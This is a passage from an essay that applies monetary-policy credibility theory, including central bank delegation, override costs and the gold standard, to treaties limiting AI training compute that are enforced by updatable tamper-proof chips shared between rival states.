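To apply this to A's limit, let π be the number of factors of ten by which A's largest training run exceeds 10^26 FLOP, so that π = 1 means a run of 10^27 FLOP. Let πe be the excess that B expects. The term ½π² represents the harm that larger runs do to A, such as accidents with systems its engineers poorly understand. The term b(π − πe) is the advantage A gets from exceeding the limit by more than B expected. If B expected the run, it will have trained a similar model or taken other precautions, so A gains no lead.

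If A alone holds the update key, it is in the position of the policymaker with discretion. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, treat discretion as a rule that gives no guarantees about future behavior, which fairly describes a limit that A can revise at will. B expects A to carry out a run of 10^28, A does so, and A loses 2 without gaining a lead. If A could not alter the chips, both states would stay at 10^26. The last row of the table is the case in which A signs an update after B has come to rely on the limit.

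On this account A has its own reasons to want a limit it cannot lift. Kydland and Prescott similarly argue that workers who control a government might choose a constitution that prevents them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because capitalists who feel safe save more, and the extra capital raises wages.

The comparison has limits. The numbers are only illustrative, and the value of a lead in AI may not grow linearly, as the benefit of surprise does in the model. A more serious limit is that B differs from the public in the model, which consists of many wage setters who only want to forecast inflation correctly. They also share the policymaker's goals and may even be glad of the extra employment. B is a single player with its own interests, and much of what A gains from a lead comes at B's expense. B can also do a large run itself, so A has to worry about B's temptation too, and either state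 might move first out of fear that the other is about to. But B can decide how it would respond to a breach and announce this in advance, which millions of wage setters could hardly do.

The analogy also fails if A needs to break the limit only once. A central bank chooses inflation again every year, and Barro and Gordon show that this repetition restrains it. Suppose that after a surprise people expect inflation of 2 for one year and then trust the policymaker again. A policymaker who breaks a zero-inflation rule gains 2 this year and loses 2 next year. If it values next year's losses at a fraction q of this year's, the loss counts as only 2q today, which is less than the gain, so nobody will believe a promise of zero inflation. People can believe a promise of somewhat higher inflation because it leaves less to gain from a surprise. The lowest credible rate is 2(1 − q)/(1 + q), which is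 about 0.1 if q = 0.9, about 0.7 if q = 0.5, and 2 if the policymaker does not care about next year.

If one run of 10^28 gave A a lasting lead, A would have little reason to care whether B trusted it afterwards. q would then be close to zero, and A's reputation would support no limit better than the one B expects under discretion. Delaying the decisive moment by years would help little if both states knew when it would come. In the model, the policymaker is certain to cheat in the last period, so people have no reason to trust it in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. *Reputation and monetary policy* (Barro, 1986) lists reputation's dependence on an endless future as one of two shortcomings of the earlier model.

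An uncertain end does less damage. If q would otherwise be 0.9, a one-in-three chance each year that somebody gains a decisive lead lowers it to 0.6 and raises the lowest credible excess from about 0.1 to 0.5. Most breaches would probably not be decisive. A run ten times larger might put A ahead by some months, and A would still need B's cooperation in trade and much else. But B most fears a breach after which A would no longer need B's trust, and reputation gives little protection against that.

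### Giving the decision to someone less tempted

In 1985, the American economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than they do. *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* explains how this would work. In the model above, if the banker gives inflation four times as much weight as society does, the banker raises inflation only until 4π = 2, which gives a rate of 0.5. People expect 0.5, so there is no surprise, and society's loss, calculated with its own weight on inflation, is ½ × 0.25 = 0.125 instead of 2.

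The legislature will still complain about this banker, because once people have agreed their wages, it would prefer lower interest rates and more inflation. But it will reappoint the banker when the term ends, because the appointment keeps expected inflation low for the next year. Rogoff adds that long terms may help too, since a banker who expects many years in the job has more reason to protect the bank's reputation.

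The ideal appointee would care about other things besides inflation. A government sometimes has good reason to allow more inflation, for example if it has to reduce the real value of its debts to prepare for a war, and a banker who cared only about inflation would refuse. The public also cannot directly observe what a banker cares about. Rogoff replies that a candidate's career, past statements and even choice of friends give some indication, as they do with politicians.

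A could do something similar by giving its update key to a safety agency whose director considers a run of 10^27 far more dangerous than the cabinet does. B would examine the director's record much as investors examine a new central banker's. B would have to accept that a good director might sometimes raise the limit, for instance if defenders needed a larger model to find flaws in critical software before attackers did.

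### McCallum's objection

The arrangement depends on the government leaving its appointee alone. Rogoff concedes that one cannot lightly dismiss the view that a central bank is a "mere veil", which the government will overrule as soon as the two have a real disagreement. Bennett McCallum made this view a central part of *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argues that contracts between a government and its central bank "merely relocate" the motive for breaking the promise, and that the belief that they remove it is one of the two fallacies.

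Suppose the contract fines the central banker for every point of inflation. The fine removes the banker's temptation only if the banker expects the government to collect it. Once people have agreed their wages, the government wants surprise inflation as much as before, so it would rather waive the fine, and the banker knows this. Together, the government and the bank still have their original loss function and still choose inflation of 2. If the government could bind itself to collecting the fine, it could have bound itself to zero inflation in the same way, without a contract.

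*Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Jensen 1997) supports McCallum with a formal model in which delegation does not solve the credibility problem if the government can redo it at any time at no cost. Adding a cost of replacing the banker improves outcomes that were falling short of the best policy, but makes the best policy itself less credible. The reason may be that a policymaker keeps its promise partly for fear of a larger loss next year. In the Barro–Gordon example that loss is 2, and if the cost of replacing the banker reduced it to 1, the policymaker would have less reason to keep its promise.

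McCallum's objection applies the critics' argument about update channels to a key holder other than the committed party. If A's government can dismiss the director of the safety agency, then when A's leaders decide on a run of 10^27, they will appoint a replacement who will sign.

The strength of McCallum's argument depends on who must approve a change. It is strong against an agency that the committed party can reorganize. A central bank normally belongs to the government that made the promise, so it is natural to treat the two as one body with one motive. A chip's key holder, however, can be outside the committed party's control. If A cannot update the rules without the signature of its rival B, the argument is weak, because A and B decide together and have no joint motive to take B by surprise. A might offer B something in return for a higher limit, but a change that B has agreed to is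 not a breach. If A needs only C and D to sign, the argument regains some of its force, because A might win them over.

### When taking the power back is slow

Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, reply to McCallum that governments often cannot take back a delegated power at will. Political institutions can delay changes to the arrangement, reduce what the government would gain from them, or rule them out. They give the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. Most of its founding rules are in the European Union's treaties, which the member states can amend only unanimously, so no single government can change those rules to create surprise inflation before an election.

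Delegating a power may still be useful even if the government can eventually take it back, because a surprise works only on people who have not yet adjusted. If repealing a central bank's charter takes two years and most wage agreements last one year, workers will have renegotiated their wages before the new policy begins. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress might legislate monetary and fiscal policy rules that took effect only after two years. It is less clear how long B would need to adjust, since building data centers takes longer than renegotiating wages.

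Rogoff adds that hearings and debates slow down a legislature only if someone in it wants to use them to cause delay. With inflation there is usually someone, because surprise inflation helps debtors at the expense of creditors. This condition matters a good deal for chips. If A's parliament were voting on whether to raise the limit, a party worried about AI accidents or companies that could not afford the larger runs might hold up the vote, but during a military crisis with B, there might be nobody who wanted to delay it.

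A's constitution therefore affects how much B can trust an agency in A. *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments* argues that an independent central bank is a more effective commitment in countries with several veto players in government. Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, cites two other studies that find something similar when the veto players want different things. An agency in a state with a divided legislature would deserve more trust than an identical one in a state where a single party holds every office.

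Governments' treatment of central banks suggests that delegated power is fairly durable. *Central bank independence in Latin America* (Bodea 2022) counts 13 clear reversals of central banks' legal independence in the region between 1970 and 2019. Most were small changes to the law, which often let the government borrow from the bank on better terms, and major reversals were rare. The count covers only legal changes, so it leaves out cases in which a president pressured a central banker in private. Still, it supports the argument in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann 2003), which criticizes other scholars for assuming either that a government loses nothing by overriding a central bank or that the loss is infinite.

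### When nobody knows the right limit in advance

Perino accepts McCallum's point that a government has no better means of protecting a delegation than of protecting a policy. In Perino's model, the government promises to pay a company if it completes a project. Once the project is complete, the government would rather keep the money. It can write the promise into law beforehand at some cost, and changing the law later costs the same amount. Suppose the payment is 10 million euros and each euro of public money costs society 1.20 euros because taxes do some harm to the economy. Breaking the promise would then save 12 million, so the company will believe it only if changing the law would cost at least 12 million.

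The government could instead let an official set the payment and protect that decision with the same kind of law. If everyone knew from the start what the project was worth, this would achieve nothing, and McCallum would be right.

Delegation does help if the value of the project becomes clear only later. The government would like to pay less for a project that turns out to be nearly worthless, but it cannot keep the power to reduce payments, because it would then pay nothing for any project. An official without this temptation can reduce the payment when there is good reason to, and companies will still trust the official to pay for useful work. Having an official does not itself bind the government, but it makes the arrangement worth more to the government, which will therefore spend more on making it hard to overturn. Companies can then believe larger promises.

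This seems to fit AI chips well, because a limit in FLOP can become outdated. Within a few years, better algorithms might make runs well below 10^26 FLOP dangerous, or better safeguards might make larger runs acceptable. If A holds the key, B has trouble telling an honest revision from a breach, much as outsiders did when Anthropic revised its pledge. A separate key holder who did not stand to gain from a larger run could make honest revisions with less suspicion, and A could then more easily accept strong protections against interfering with that key holder.

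Perino's result holds only if the official is free of the government's temptation and responds at least somewhat to new information. A committee that never changed the limit would be no better than a fixed rule, and McCallum's objection would apply again to a committee that A could pressure.

A could try to do without a key holder by writing the adjustments into the rule itself. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* calls a rule activist if it prescribes different responses to different circumstances. The chips might, for example, lower the limit by a set percentage each year to allow for better algorithms. This would work for changes the designers can foresee. Rogoff doubts that lawmakers can foresee enough. He warns that a vague clause for unforeseen events invites abuse, and that a long list of precise conditions makes compliance hard to check.

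### Keeping a promise without being bound to it

The other fallacy McCallum attacks in *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?* is the belief that a central bank with nothing to bind it will inevitably produce too much inflation. He accepts that central bankers feel the temptation. He suggested that the Federal Reserve in 1996 would have liked unemployment of 4 to 4.5 percent instead of 5.5 to 6 percent if it could have had this without inflation. But he argues that thoughtful central bankers don't try to surprise people regularly, because they understand that people will come to expect it. They act as if their choices had no effect on the gap between actual and expected inflation. In the Barro–Gordon model, this leaves only the term ½π² to minimize, so the best choice is zero inflation.

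Breaking a rule that people believe would still gain 2 on any given day. McCallum's central banker passes up this gain through understanding and self-discipline, but the next one may not.

The history of US interest rates gives the argument some support. McCallum compares them with a formula by the economist John Taylor, which gives a higher rate when inflation or output is above its target. From the start of 1974 until late 1980, the formula's rate was always at least 3 percentage points above the actual one, and for a while in early 1980 the gap was more than 10 points. Inflation then fell from over 13 percent in 1980 to under 4 percent in 1983, although no new law had bound the Federal Reserve to low inflation. A policymaker with discretion can therefore behave responsibly, but the Federal Reserve had been far too lax by Taylor's standard for most of the previous decade, and anyone who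 had to rely on it in 1974 would have had trouble predicting when that would change.

McCallum (2010) still sees a use for delegation. *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* defends central bank independence on the ground that easier money raises output and employment within two or three months, while inflation takes a year or two to respond. An impatient policymaker will therefore ease too much, and a central bank with some protection from daily politics can be more patient. A larger training run might likewise give A a lead within months and provoke a dangerous race over several years. A safety agency with long terms of office could improve A's decisions even if A had the power to abolish it.

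McCallum's defense of discretion weakens the critics' case against update channels, because A may be able to change its limit and still have good reason not to. If A and B expect to make many agreements over the coming decades, A's leaders may see that B will restrain itself only as long as they do. But McCallum's central banker resists temptation because surprises cannot work regularly, and that reason does not apply if A needs only one surprise. If A's leaders came to believe that a single large run would settle the contest, B would be much safer with a limit that A could not change without B's signature.

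## The reply that a costly update still leaves a commitment

People who defend update channels usually concede that A might one day get its limit raised, but they deny that this leaves B with nothing to rely on. They argue that a commitment only has to make A lose more from a breach than it would gain. If it does, B can predict that A will keep to the limit, whatever B thinks of A's character. The override cost is what the committed party must give up to get the rule changed, in money, time, reputation or concessions. Shared keys, notice periods and public logs are all meant to raise it.

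Economists have long thought about fixed exchange rates this way, since a government can always abandon the rate it has set. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, hold that the stronger such a commitment is, the more it costs to depart from it. They add that this cost is a key reason policymakers hold back from strong commitments. A government that may need to devalue in a crisis doesn't want devaluing to be very costly.

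The override cost can therefore be too high as well as too low. Lohmann recommends setting it low enough that defecting is sometimes worthwhile, but high enough that it isn't always. The gold standard seems to have had such a cost for a time. Countries could leave whenever they liked, and some did, but many governments made great sacrifices to stay.

### Dismissing a central banker at a price

Lohmann had formalized this idea in 1992. The model begins with Rogoff's inflation-averse central banker, who keeps inflation low but responds too little to unusual events such as a severe recession. In Lohmann's model, the government can dismiss or overrule the banker, but it incurs a cost if it does. In normal times, stepping in isn't worth the cost. After an extreme shock it would be, and the banker knows this, so the banker gives way just enough that the government no longer gains by stepping in.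 The government gets a flexible policy in emergencies without dismissing the banker or incurring the cost.

In the earlier inflation example, the policymaker's loss was ½π² − b(π − πe), where b is the benefit of each point of surprise inflation. Here b changes from year to year, as it does in a similar model in Mihov and Sibert's *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (2002). In an ordinary year b = 2, and a banker who gives inflation four times its usual weight chooses a rate of 0.5. The government would prefer 2. Its gain from overruling the banker is half the square of the gap between the two rates, or ½ × 1.5² = 1.125. If overruling the banker adds 2 to the government's loss, the government leaves the banker alone.

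In a crisis year b = 4. The banker would like inflation of 1 and the government would like 4, so overruling would gain the government 4.5, well above the cost of 2. The banker avoids being overruled by raising inflation to 2. The government would then gain 2 by overruling, which equals the cost, so it does not overrule.

If a safety agency held A's update key, its director might behave like this banker. The director would refuse routine requests for larger runs, but in an emergency might approve a modest increase to keep the cabinet from appointing someone more compliant. B could rely on the limit in most years but would have to expect it to rise somewhat in the worst ones. That may be acceptable if B has agreed in advance what counts as an emergency, but otherwise B will regard the increase as a breach.

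Mihov and Sibert doubt that a government could set up Lohmann's arrangement as designed. It would have to choose the banker's preferences and the override cost precisely, and people would have to believe that it would override the banker in a crisis and at no other time. They describe two laws that attempt something similar. New Zealand's government could override its central bank in an economic crisis, and the British Treasury could instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". Nobody can define such circumstances precisely, so an opportunistic government may claim they exist when they don't. The emergency clause in Anthropic's old policy had the same weakness, and the company broadened the clause before dropping the pledge.

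Lohmann's later work suggests that much depends on who judges the excuse. French voters would have punished a government that devalued the franc against the German mark, even if German reunification had given it a good reason, because few would have understood the explanation. The German central bank regularly missed its money supply targets, but it explained why to a small audience of bankers, wage negotiators and economists who understood, and its reputation did not suffer. However, a small expert audience usually cannot punish a government as severely as voters can.

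It might be hard to find an audience that would both recognize an unjustified change to a promise about AI chips and punish A for it. Specialists could tell whether A needed a larger run to repair critical software, but they could do little to punish A if it didn't. A's voters could remove the government, but they might be pleased that it had got ahead of B.

### How much credibility a given cost buys

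The effect of the override cost can also be calculated exactly in the inflation example. The calculation below is not from a published paper. It adds a cost c, which the policymaker incurs if it breaks its promise, to the original model with b fixed at 2.

Suppose the policymaker promises inflation of p and people believe it. If it keeps the promise, its loss is ½p². If it breaks the promise, its best choice is inflation of b, which gives a loss of ½b² − b(b − p), plus c. Without c, breaking the promise would gain it ½(b − p)². People should therefore believe the promise only if

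½(b − p)² ≤ c

The lowest inflation rate that the policymaker can credibly promise is then b − √(2c), or zero once c reaches b²/2.

| Override cost | Lowest believable inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.125 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

A promise of zero inflation needs an override cost of 2. A quarter of that cost, 0.5, halves inflation and reduces the loss from 2 to 0.5, which is three quarters of the benefit of zero inflation. The policymaker never overrides its promise in any row, because it keeps every promise that people believe.

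In the version about chips, each point of inflation stands for a factor of ten above 10^26 FLOP. With no override cost, B expects a run of 10^28 FLOP. With a cost of 0.5, A can credibly promise to stop at 10^27. The critics are right that A could still change the rule, but the chips let B expect a run ten times smaller.

In the example, A's gain from breaking the promise does not depend on what B expects, which makes the defenders' case look a little too easy. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied a government that faces a fixed political penalty if it abandons its exchange rate. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, and unemployment rises unless the government devalues. Their expectation makes devaluing more attractive, perhaps enough to outweigh the penalty. The same penalty can therefore lead either to a stable exchange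 rate with a sensible exit for emergencies or to a much worse outcome than under a rate nobody could change.

These doubts may hurt the government even while it keeps its promise. Obstfeld thought Italy in the late 1980s was probably an example. Its exchange rate was officially fixed within the European Monetary System, but its labor costs rose by 6.3 percent in 1989, compared with a European Community average of 2.6 percent, and its unemployment rate was 12 percent. He cited Italy's large public debt as a possible reason for the doubts.

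A and B could face a similar problem. Suppose A would gain 1 by breaking the limit if B were keeping its own runs small, but 3 if B were already preparing a large one. With an override cost of 2, A keeps the limit if B trusts it to and breaks the limit if B does not, so B's expectation is correct in either case. The cost would have to exceed 3 to keep A from breaking the limit when B distrusts it.

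### When the rule is all or nothing

In the table, a low override cost helps only because the policymaker can make a less ambitious promise. A cannot do this if its treaty with B fixes the limit at 10^26 FLOP. A gains 2 by going to 10^28 and the update costs it 0.5, so it breaks the limit. B foresees this, so the run gives A no lead. A then loses 2 from the run and 0.5 from the update, or 2.5 in total, compared with 2 if it had never made the promise.

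So whether a given override cost helps or does harm can depend on the limit. If the treaty had allowed runs of 10^27, A would have kept to it and lost only 0.5. Negotiators who can't raise the override cost would do better to agree on a looser limit that A will keep than on a strict one that A will override.

Some rules have no looser version. For example, the chips might refuse to run any model that hasn't passed an outside safety test, and the firmware either includes that requirement or doesn't. Even a FLOP limit may be all or nothing for B. If B believes that models become dangerous to it at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a reliable promise to stop at 10^27 is worth little. With rules like these, B gains nothing from an override cost that falls just short of the temptation.

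A partial commitment is possible again if nobody knows in advance how much A will gain from lifting a rule. Suppose that each year this gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. An override cost of 2 then protects the rule in half of all years, and a cost of 3 protects it in three quarters. B would have a promise that will probably hold this year but may not hold forever.

### Promises that may lapse at random

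Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003) asked what such a promise is worth to a central bank in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*. In their model, there is a fixed chance each quarter that a new central banker takes over, drops the old promises and makes a new plan. Each banker keeps their own promises while in office. The public knows the chance of a change and takes it into account.

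They leave out the constant temptation to create surprise inflation and study the temptation to abandon a promise once it has worked. After a shock that pushes up prices, the central bank does best to promise a mild recession that outlasts the shock. People then expect lower inflation in later quarters, which reduces inflation at once. When those quarters arrive, the promise has already had its effect, and the bank would rather let the economy recover.

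The table shows how long a promise must last, on average, to secure a given share of the gain from perfect commitment. The figure in brackets is the corresponding chance that the bank drops its plan in any one quarter.

| Share of the gain | If inflation matters far more than output | If both matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25% | 2 quarters (50%) | 4 quarters (25%) |
| At least 50% | 3 quarters (33%) | 8 quarters (12.5%) |
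| At least 75% | 6 quarters (17%) | 19 quarters (5%) |
| At least 90% | 14 quarters (7%) | 50 quarters (2%) |

Schaumburg and Tambalotti conclude that most of the gain comes at fairly low levels of credibility. This supports the case for updatable rules, because it suggests that a promise can be useful even if everyone expects its author to drop it within two years.

Debortoli, Maih and Nunes (2014), in *Loose Commitment in Medium-Scale Macroeconomic Models*, got a less encouraging result when they applied the same idea to a larger, widely used model of the US economy, with sticky wages, slow-moving investment and six kinds of shock. They found that a central bank with little credibility gains little from becoming somewhat more credible, while a bank with high credibility loses a great deal if people come to doubt it even slightly. They note that this contrasts with the earlier result.

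I think part of the contrast comes from how the two teams measure credibility. Schaumburg and Tambalotti use how long a promise lasts on average, whereas Debortoli and colleagues use the chance that the bank keeps its promise in a given quarter. An average of six quarters means an 83 percent chance of keeping the promise each quarter. When inflation and output matter equally, even a 75 percent chance secures only 29 percent of the gain in the older model, and the other 71 percent comes from raising that chance from 75 percent to certainty. The two results look much more alike when both are expressed as quarterly chances. The models still differ in other ways, so this may not explain the whole disagreement.

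The lesson for chips depends on how much harm one breach does. In these models, a central bank that drops its plan makes a new one the same day, and the economy is somewhat worse off. A promise that lasts six quarters on average is therefore worth having, although it has only an 11 percent chance of lasting three years. Even one that lasts 14 quarters on average has only a 41 percent chance. B might accept these odds if A's limit governs a long series of ordinary runs, but the shares in the table should do little to reassure B if it fears a single run that would give A a lasting lead.

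### Temptation does not come at random

Both teams assume that the chance of breaking a promise does not depend on how much the bank would gain by breaking it. This makes the mathematics easier, and both describe it as a simplification. Debortoli and colleagues offer some defense of it, noting, for example, that a central bank's committee changes members on a schedule and that pressure from politicians and the financial industry comes and goes.

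Schaumburg and Tambalotti's results show why the assumption matters. After a shock that raises wages, the central bank's gain from dropping its plan starts small and peaks about nine quarters later, when inflation is already below target but the bank is still keeping its promise of a deep recession. The temptation also grows with the depth of the promised recession. They suggest that a more realistic model might make a breach more likely when the temptation is greater.

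B could suffer much more harm if A breaks its promise only in crises than if A breaks it equally often but at random. Suppose one year in ten brings a crisis, and a breach by A would do B 20 units of harm in a crisis year and 1 unit in an ordinary year. If A breaks its promise at random in one year out of ten, B's expected harm is 0.1 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20), or 0.29 units a year. If A breaks it in every crisis and in no other year, B's expected harm is 0.1 × 20, or 2 units a year, about seven times as much.

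A's past conduct would also mislead B. After eight quiet years, B might conclude that A was reliable when A had not yet been tempted. Anthropic's pause pledge, for instance, lasted more than two years, until a long pause began to look likely.

*Credible Forward Guidance* instead lets the central bank make only promises that it will still have reason to keep. The bank promises to let the economy run hot after a recession in which interest rates could fall no further. It looks for the best plan that it would have reason to follow at every stage, including the stages at which it would most like to stop. The override-cost calculation above applies the same test, because it compares the cost with what A would gain by breaking its promise at that moment. B should apply the test to the worst year it can reasonably foresee rather than to an average year.

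### When AI raises the temptation

The worst year may be very hard to foresee if the promise concerns a technology that could change the balance of power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine this problem by supposing that the United States might acquire AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every important contest and keep that position indefinitely. They are not certain that such an advantage is possible. But if rivals expected the United States to gain one and use it to threaten their survival, they might start a war to prevent it. The United States would then want its rivals to believe a promise of restraint.

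Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that AI could raise the gain from breaking a promise above any cost the parties set beforehand. In the override-cost example, complete credibility requires a cost of b²/2, which is 2 when b = 2. If progress in AI triples b to 6, the required cost rises ninefold to 18. The old cost of 2 would then support only a promise to stay within 10,000 times the original limit, which would allow a run of 10^30 FLOP.

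The cost may also shrink while the temptation grows. A fine that seems ruinous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer. A dominant state would have little to fear if others later refused to cooperate with it. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a government for breaking its word to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

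Their other difficulty is the type shift problem. A state's aims can change, even under the same leaders. People who sincerely promised restraint may think differently once domination is within reach. Patell and Guest point out that no official has ever held that much power, so rivals have little evidence about how anyone would behave with it.

The problems of changing aims and shifting power are connected. If A would lose more by breaking the limit than even its most aggressive possible government could gain, B need not care much who wins A's next election. Changing aims matter when the loss is large enough to restrain a moderate government but too small to restrain an aggressive one. The power shift makes this situation more likely because it increases what an aggressive government could gain.

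### Costly signals and foreclosure guarantees

Patell and Guest distinguish two ways of making restraint believable. A costly signal is an action whose cost either reveals something about a state's intentions or changes its incentives. A foreclosure guarantee makes the forbidden action impossible or extremely difficult, so the state's intentions no longer matter.

The important question about a costly signal is whether breaking the promise changes what the state pays. Some costs stay the same whatever the state does later, such as the money it spends at the start or a fixed yearly expense. Patell and Guest show that, in their model, these costs cannot separate a restrained state from an aggressive one. An aggressive state gains more from avoiding a preventive war, since it hopes to dominate everyone afterwards, so it will pay at least as much to look harmless. By this reasoning, the billions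 A has spent on tamper-proof chips should not by themselves convince B that A is restrained.

Costs that depend on a state's later conduct can make its commitment credible. A state might stake its reputation on a public promise, or hand over something valuable that it gets back only if it complies. In Patell and Guest's model, such a cost restrains even an aggressive state if the cost is at least as large as the state's gain from using its advantage. This is essentially the override-cost condition. An updatable chip imposes this kind of cost if changing its rules is costly for A, but it adds very little if A can change them at no cost.

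One of their more speculative ideas is an escrow, in which a third party holds something that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. They think AI chips might be suitable. The United States could place many of them in a country it did not control and use them over the internet, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Unlike money that the United States gets back on a fixed date, the chips could stay there indefinitely without lying idle. Their value might also rise as AI became more useful, so the penalty could keep up with the temptation to break the promise better than a sum of money would. But a state with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force, unless the host could destroy them first.

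A foreclosure guarantee avoids having to set the right price. FlexHEG chips that prevented anyone from building AI systems with certain dangerous capabilities would be one example, though Patell and Guest doubt that such a rule could cover enough. An AI system that cannot design weapons may still make scientific discoveries that people can turn into weapons, and it may help build a successor without the restriction. Secret data centers would be a problem here too.

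Patell and Guest describe foreclosure guarantees as particularly strong versions of promises that are costly to break, so the two differ in degree. A limit that A cannot lift without B's signature is close to foreclosure.

### How much doubt a rival can accept

B may not need complete reassurance. In Patell and Guest's model, B compares the harm from a preventive war with the harm it would suffer if A gained a decisive advantage and used it to dominate B. If war would cause B 5 units of harm and domination would cause 100, B refrains from war as long as it puts the chance of domination at 5 percent or less.

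Patell and Guest argue that real governments might be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use one against them. Say that B puts the first chance at 40 percent, the second at 50 percent given the first, and the third at 50 percent given the first two. The overall risk is then 10 percent, which is high enough for war. If an imperfect commitment persuades B that the chance of A using its advantage is only 20 percent, the overall risk falls to 4 percent and B holds back. The commitment also may not have to last forever, since B might expect to catch up within a few years.

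Patell and Guest think credible restraint would take a great deal of policy work and technical breakthroughs in the hardest case, where rivals are confident that the United States will get the advantage and will want to use it. They consider the more uncertain case realistic, and think partial measures could be enough to prevent a war in that case.

Their argument is less reassuring about an arms race. B tolerates some risk in the example because the alternative is war, which would be terrible. But B could also respond to its doubts by starting a large training run of its own, which would harm it far less than war and might even benefit it. If this response reduces B's payoff by only 0.5 units and protects it just as well, B will keep its own runs small only while it puts the risk at 0.5 percent or less. The commitment in the example reduced the risk from 10 percent to only 4 percent, so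 it would prevent the war, but B would still join the race.

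## The case against removing the update channel

Chips whose limit nobody can change are one answer to B's doubts, but A might abandon them once the limit became too burdensome, or keep using them after the limit had stopped preventing what B fears.

A permanent limit can be worse for B than an adjustable one if A would abandon it in an emergency. Suppose A can easily raise the limit. Each year there is a 20 percent chance that it does so because a larger run looks useful, and a further 5 percent chance that it does so in an emergency. Either way, the limit rises to 10^27 FLOP, which does B 1 unit of harm, so B's expected harm is 0.25 units a year. Now suppose nobody can change the limit. A keeps it in ordinary years, but in an emergency it replaces the chips with ones that have no limit, which does B 10 units of harm. B's expected harm is then 0.5 units a year. If the chance of an emergency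 were only 2 percent, the permanent limit would be slightly better for B, at 0.2 units against 0.22.

Replacing chips takes years, so B would get some warning, unless A had learned to open the enclosures.

### The gold standard's exception for war

Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its notes for gold at a fixed price. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that before 1914 this promise had an exception that the public understood. In a major war, the government could stop paying out gold and print money to cover its costs, as long as it returned to the old price some time afterward.

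The exception made it easier to borrow. Lenders accepted wartime debt on reasonable terms because they expected the government to repay them eventually in money worth as much gold as before. A government that failed to return to the old price could expect worse terms in its next war. Bordo and Kydland add that an ideal rule would have many exceptions, but a long list would be hard to follow and would make people doubt the government's intentions. A practical rule might therefore include only the most important exception.

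Britain stopped paying out gold in February 1797, after a run on the country banks and under threat of a French invasion. People expected the suspension to last for months, but it lasted until 1821, six years after the war ended. Bordo and Kydland regard the postwar delays as departures from the rule. Still, Britain returned to gold at the old price, although falling prices hurt farmers and the industrial area around Birmingham. Bordo and Kydland suggest that this record may have helped Britain borrow for the First World War. Britain returned to gold at the old price again in 1925, after that war.

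The United States suspended gold payments during its Civil War and resumed them in 1879, under a law that had passed Congress by one vote. Investors seem to have expected the return to gold. Bonds payable in paper dollars carried lower interest than bonds payable in gold, which suggests buyers thought the paper dollar would gain value.

Flexibility in banking panics may have helped too. In 1847, 1857 and 1866, the Bank of England was free to issue extra notes without gold behind them, and it withdrew them soon afterwards. Bordo and Kydland think the Bank made the gold promise more credible by stopping panics, because a panic was one of the main things that could have ended the promise.

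This history shows that a promise with a well-understood exception can last for generations, but not that people believed the promise because of the exception, since Bordo and Kydland have no gold standard without such an exception for comparison. The countries that kept to the rule also had unusually stable politics, and Britain profited from being the center of the system. Italy was off gold more often than on it. While Italy was off gold between 1866 and 1883, investors demanded over 2 percentage points more interest from it than from France, and almost nothing extra once it returned. But after Italy left again in 1894, the gap eventually fell to half a point, because the government behaved as if it were still on gold. Investors apparently cared about the government's conduct as well as its formal rule.

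An exception for war would work badly for A's limit. British lenders generally wanted Britain to win its wars, but B might be A's enemy, and the limit would then lapse when B most needed it. A better exception would cover an event that B could check for itself and that gave A no advantage, such as a proven flaw in the operation counter.

### Argentina's fixed peso

Argentina's Convertibility Law of 1991 was closer to a rule without exceptions. It fixed the peso at one US dollar and required the central bank to hold reserves against the pesos it issued. The International Monetary Fund, which worked with Argentina almost continuously from then on, later judged the law enormously successful in stabilizing prices quickly.

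Levy Yeyati, De la Torre and Schmukler (2003), in *Living and Dying with Hard Pegs*, agree about the stability but deny that the law made the government more disciplined. The law also encouraged people to borrow and save in dollars. A devaluation would have ruined anyone who earned pesos and owed dollars, so leaving the arrangement became very costly. The government raised that cost further to convince people that it would stay. By the end of the 1990s, the country had an overvalued currency, weak growth and rising debt, and people began to pull their money out of the peso and the banks.

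In December 2001 and January 2002, Argentina's government froze part of the country's bank deposits, defaulted on part of its debt and gave up the fixed exchange rate. The peso lost more than two thirds of its dollar value within six months. Levy Yeyati and his co-authors conclude that the high cost of leaving the fixed rate deepened the crisis once Argentina had to leave, and that some other ways of leaving would have done less damage. The IMF's evaluators similarly thought that the money spent defending the rate in 2001 could have been used to soften the exit.

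Argentina had in effect made its commitment credible by making it very harmful to override. That worked for about a decade, but when the pressure to leave outweighed the expected harm, the country left and suffered that harm in full. A would be in a similar position if its chips had a permanent limit, since it could escape the limit only by scrapping them.

Argentina is an imperfect example of an unchangeable rule, because Congress could repeal the law and did. It is also unclear whether a wartime-style exception would have saved it. Bordo and Kydland list Argentina among the countries that repeatedly left the gold standard, when such an exception was available, so the cause may lie in Argentina's politics and public finances. Argentina is better evidence that rigid promises can end badly than that people trust them less from the start.

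### Flaws that nobody can repair

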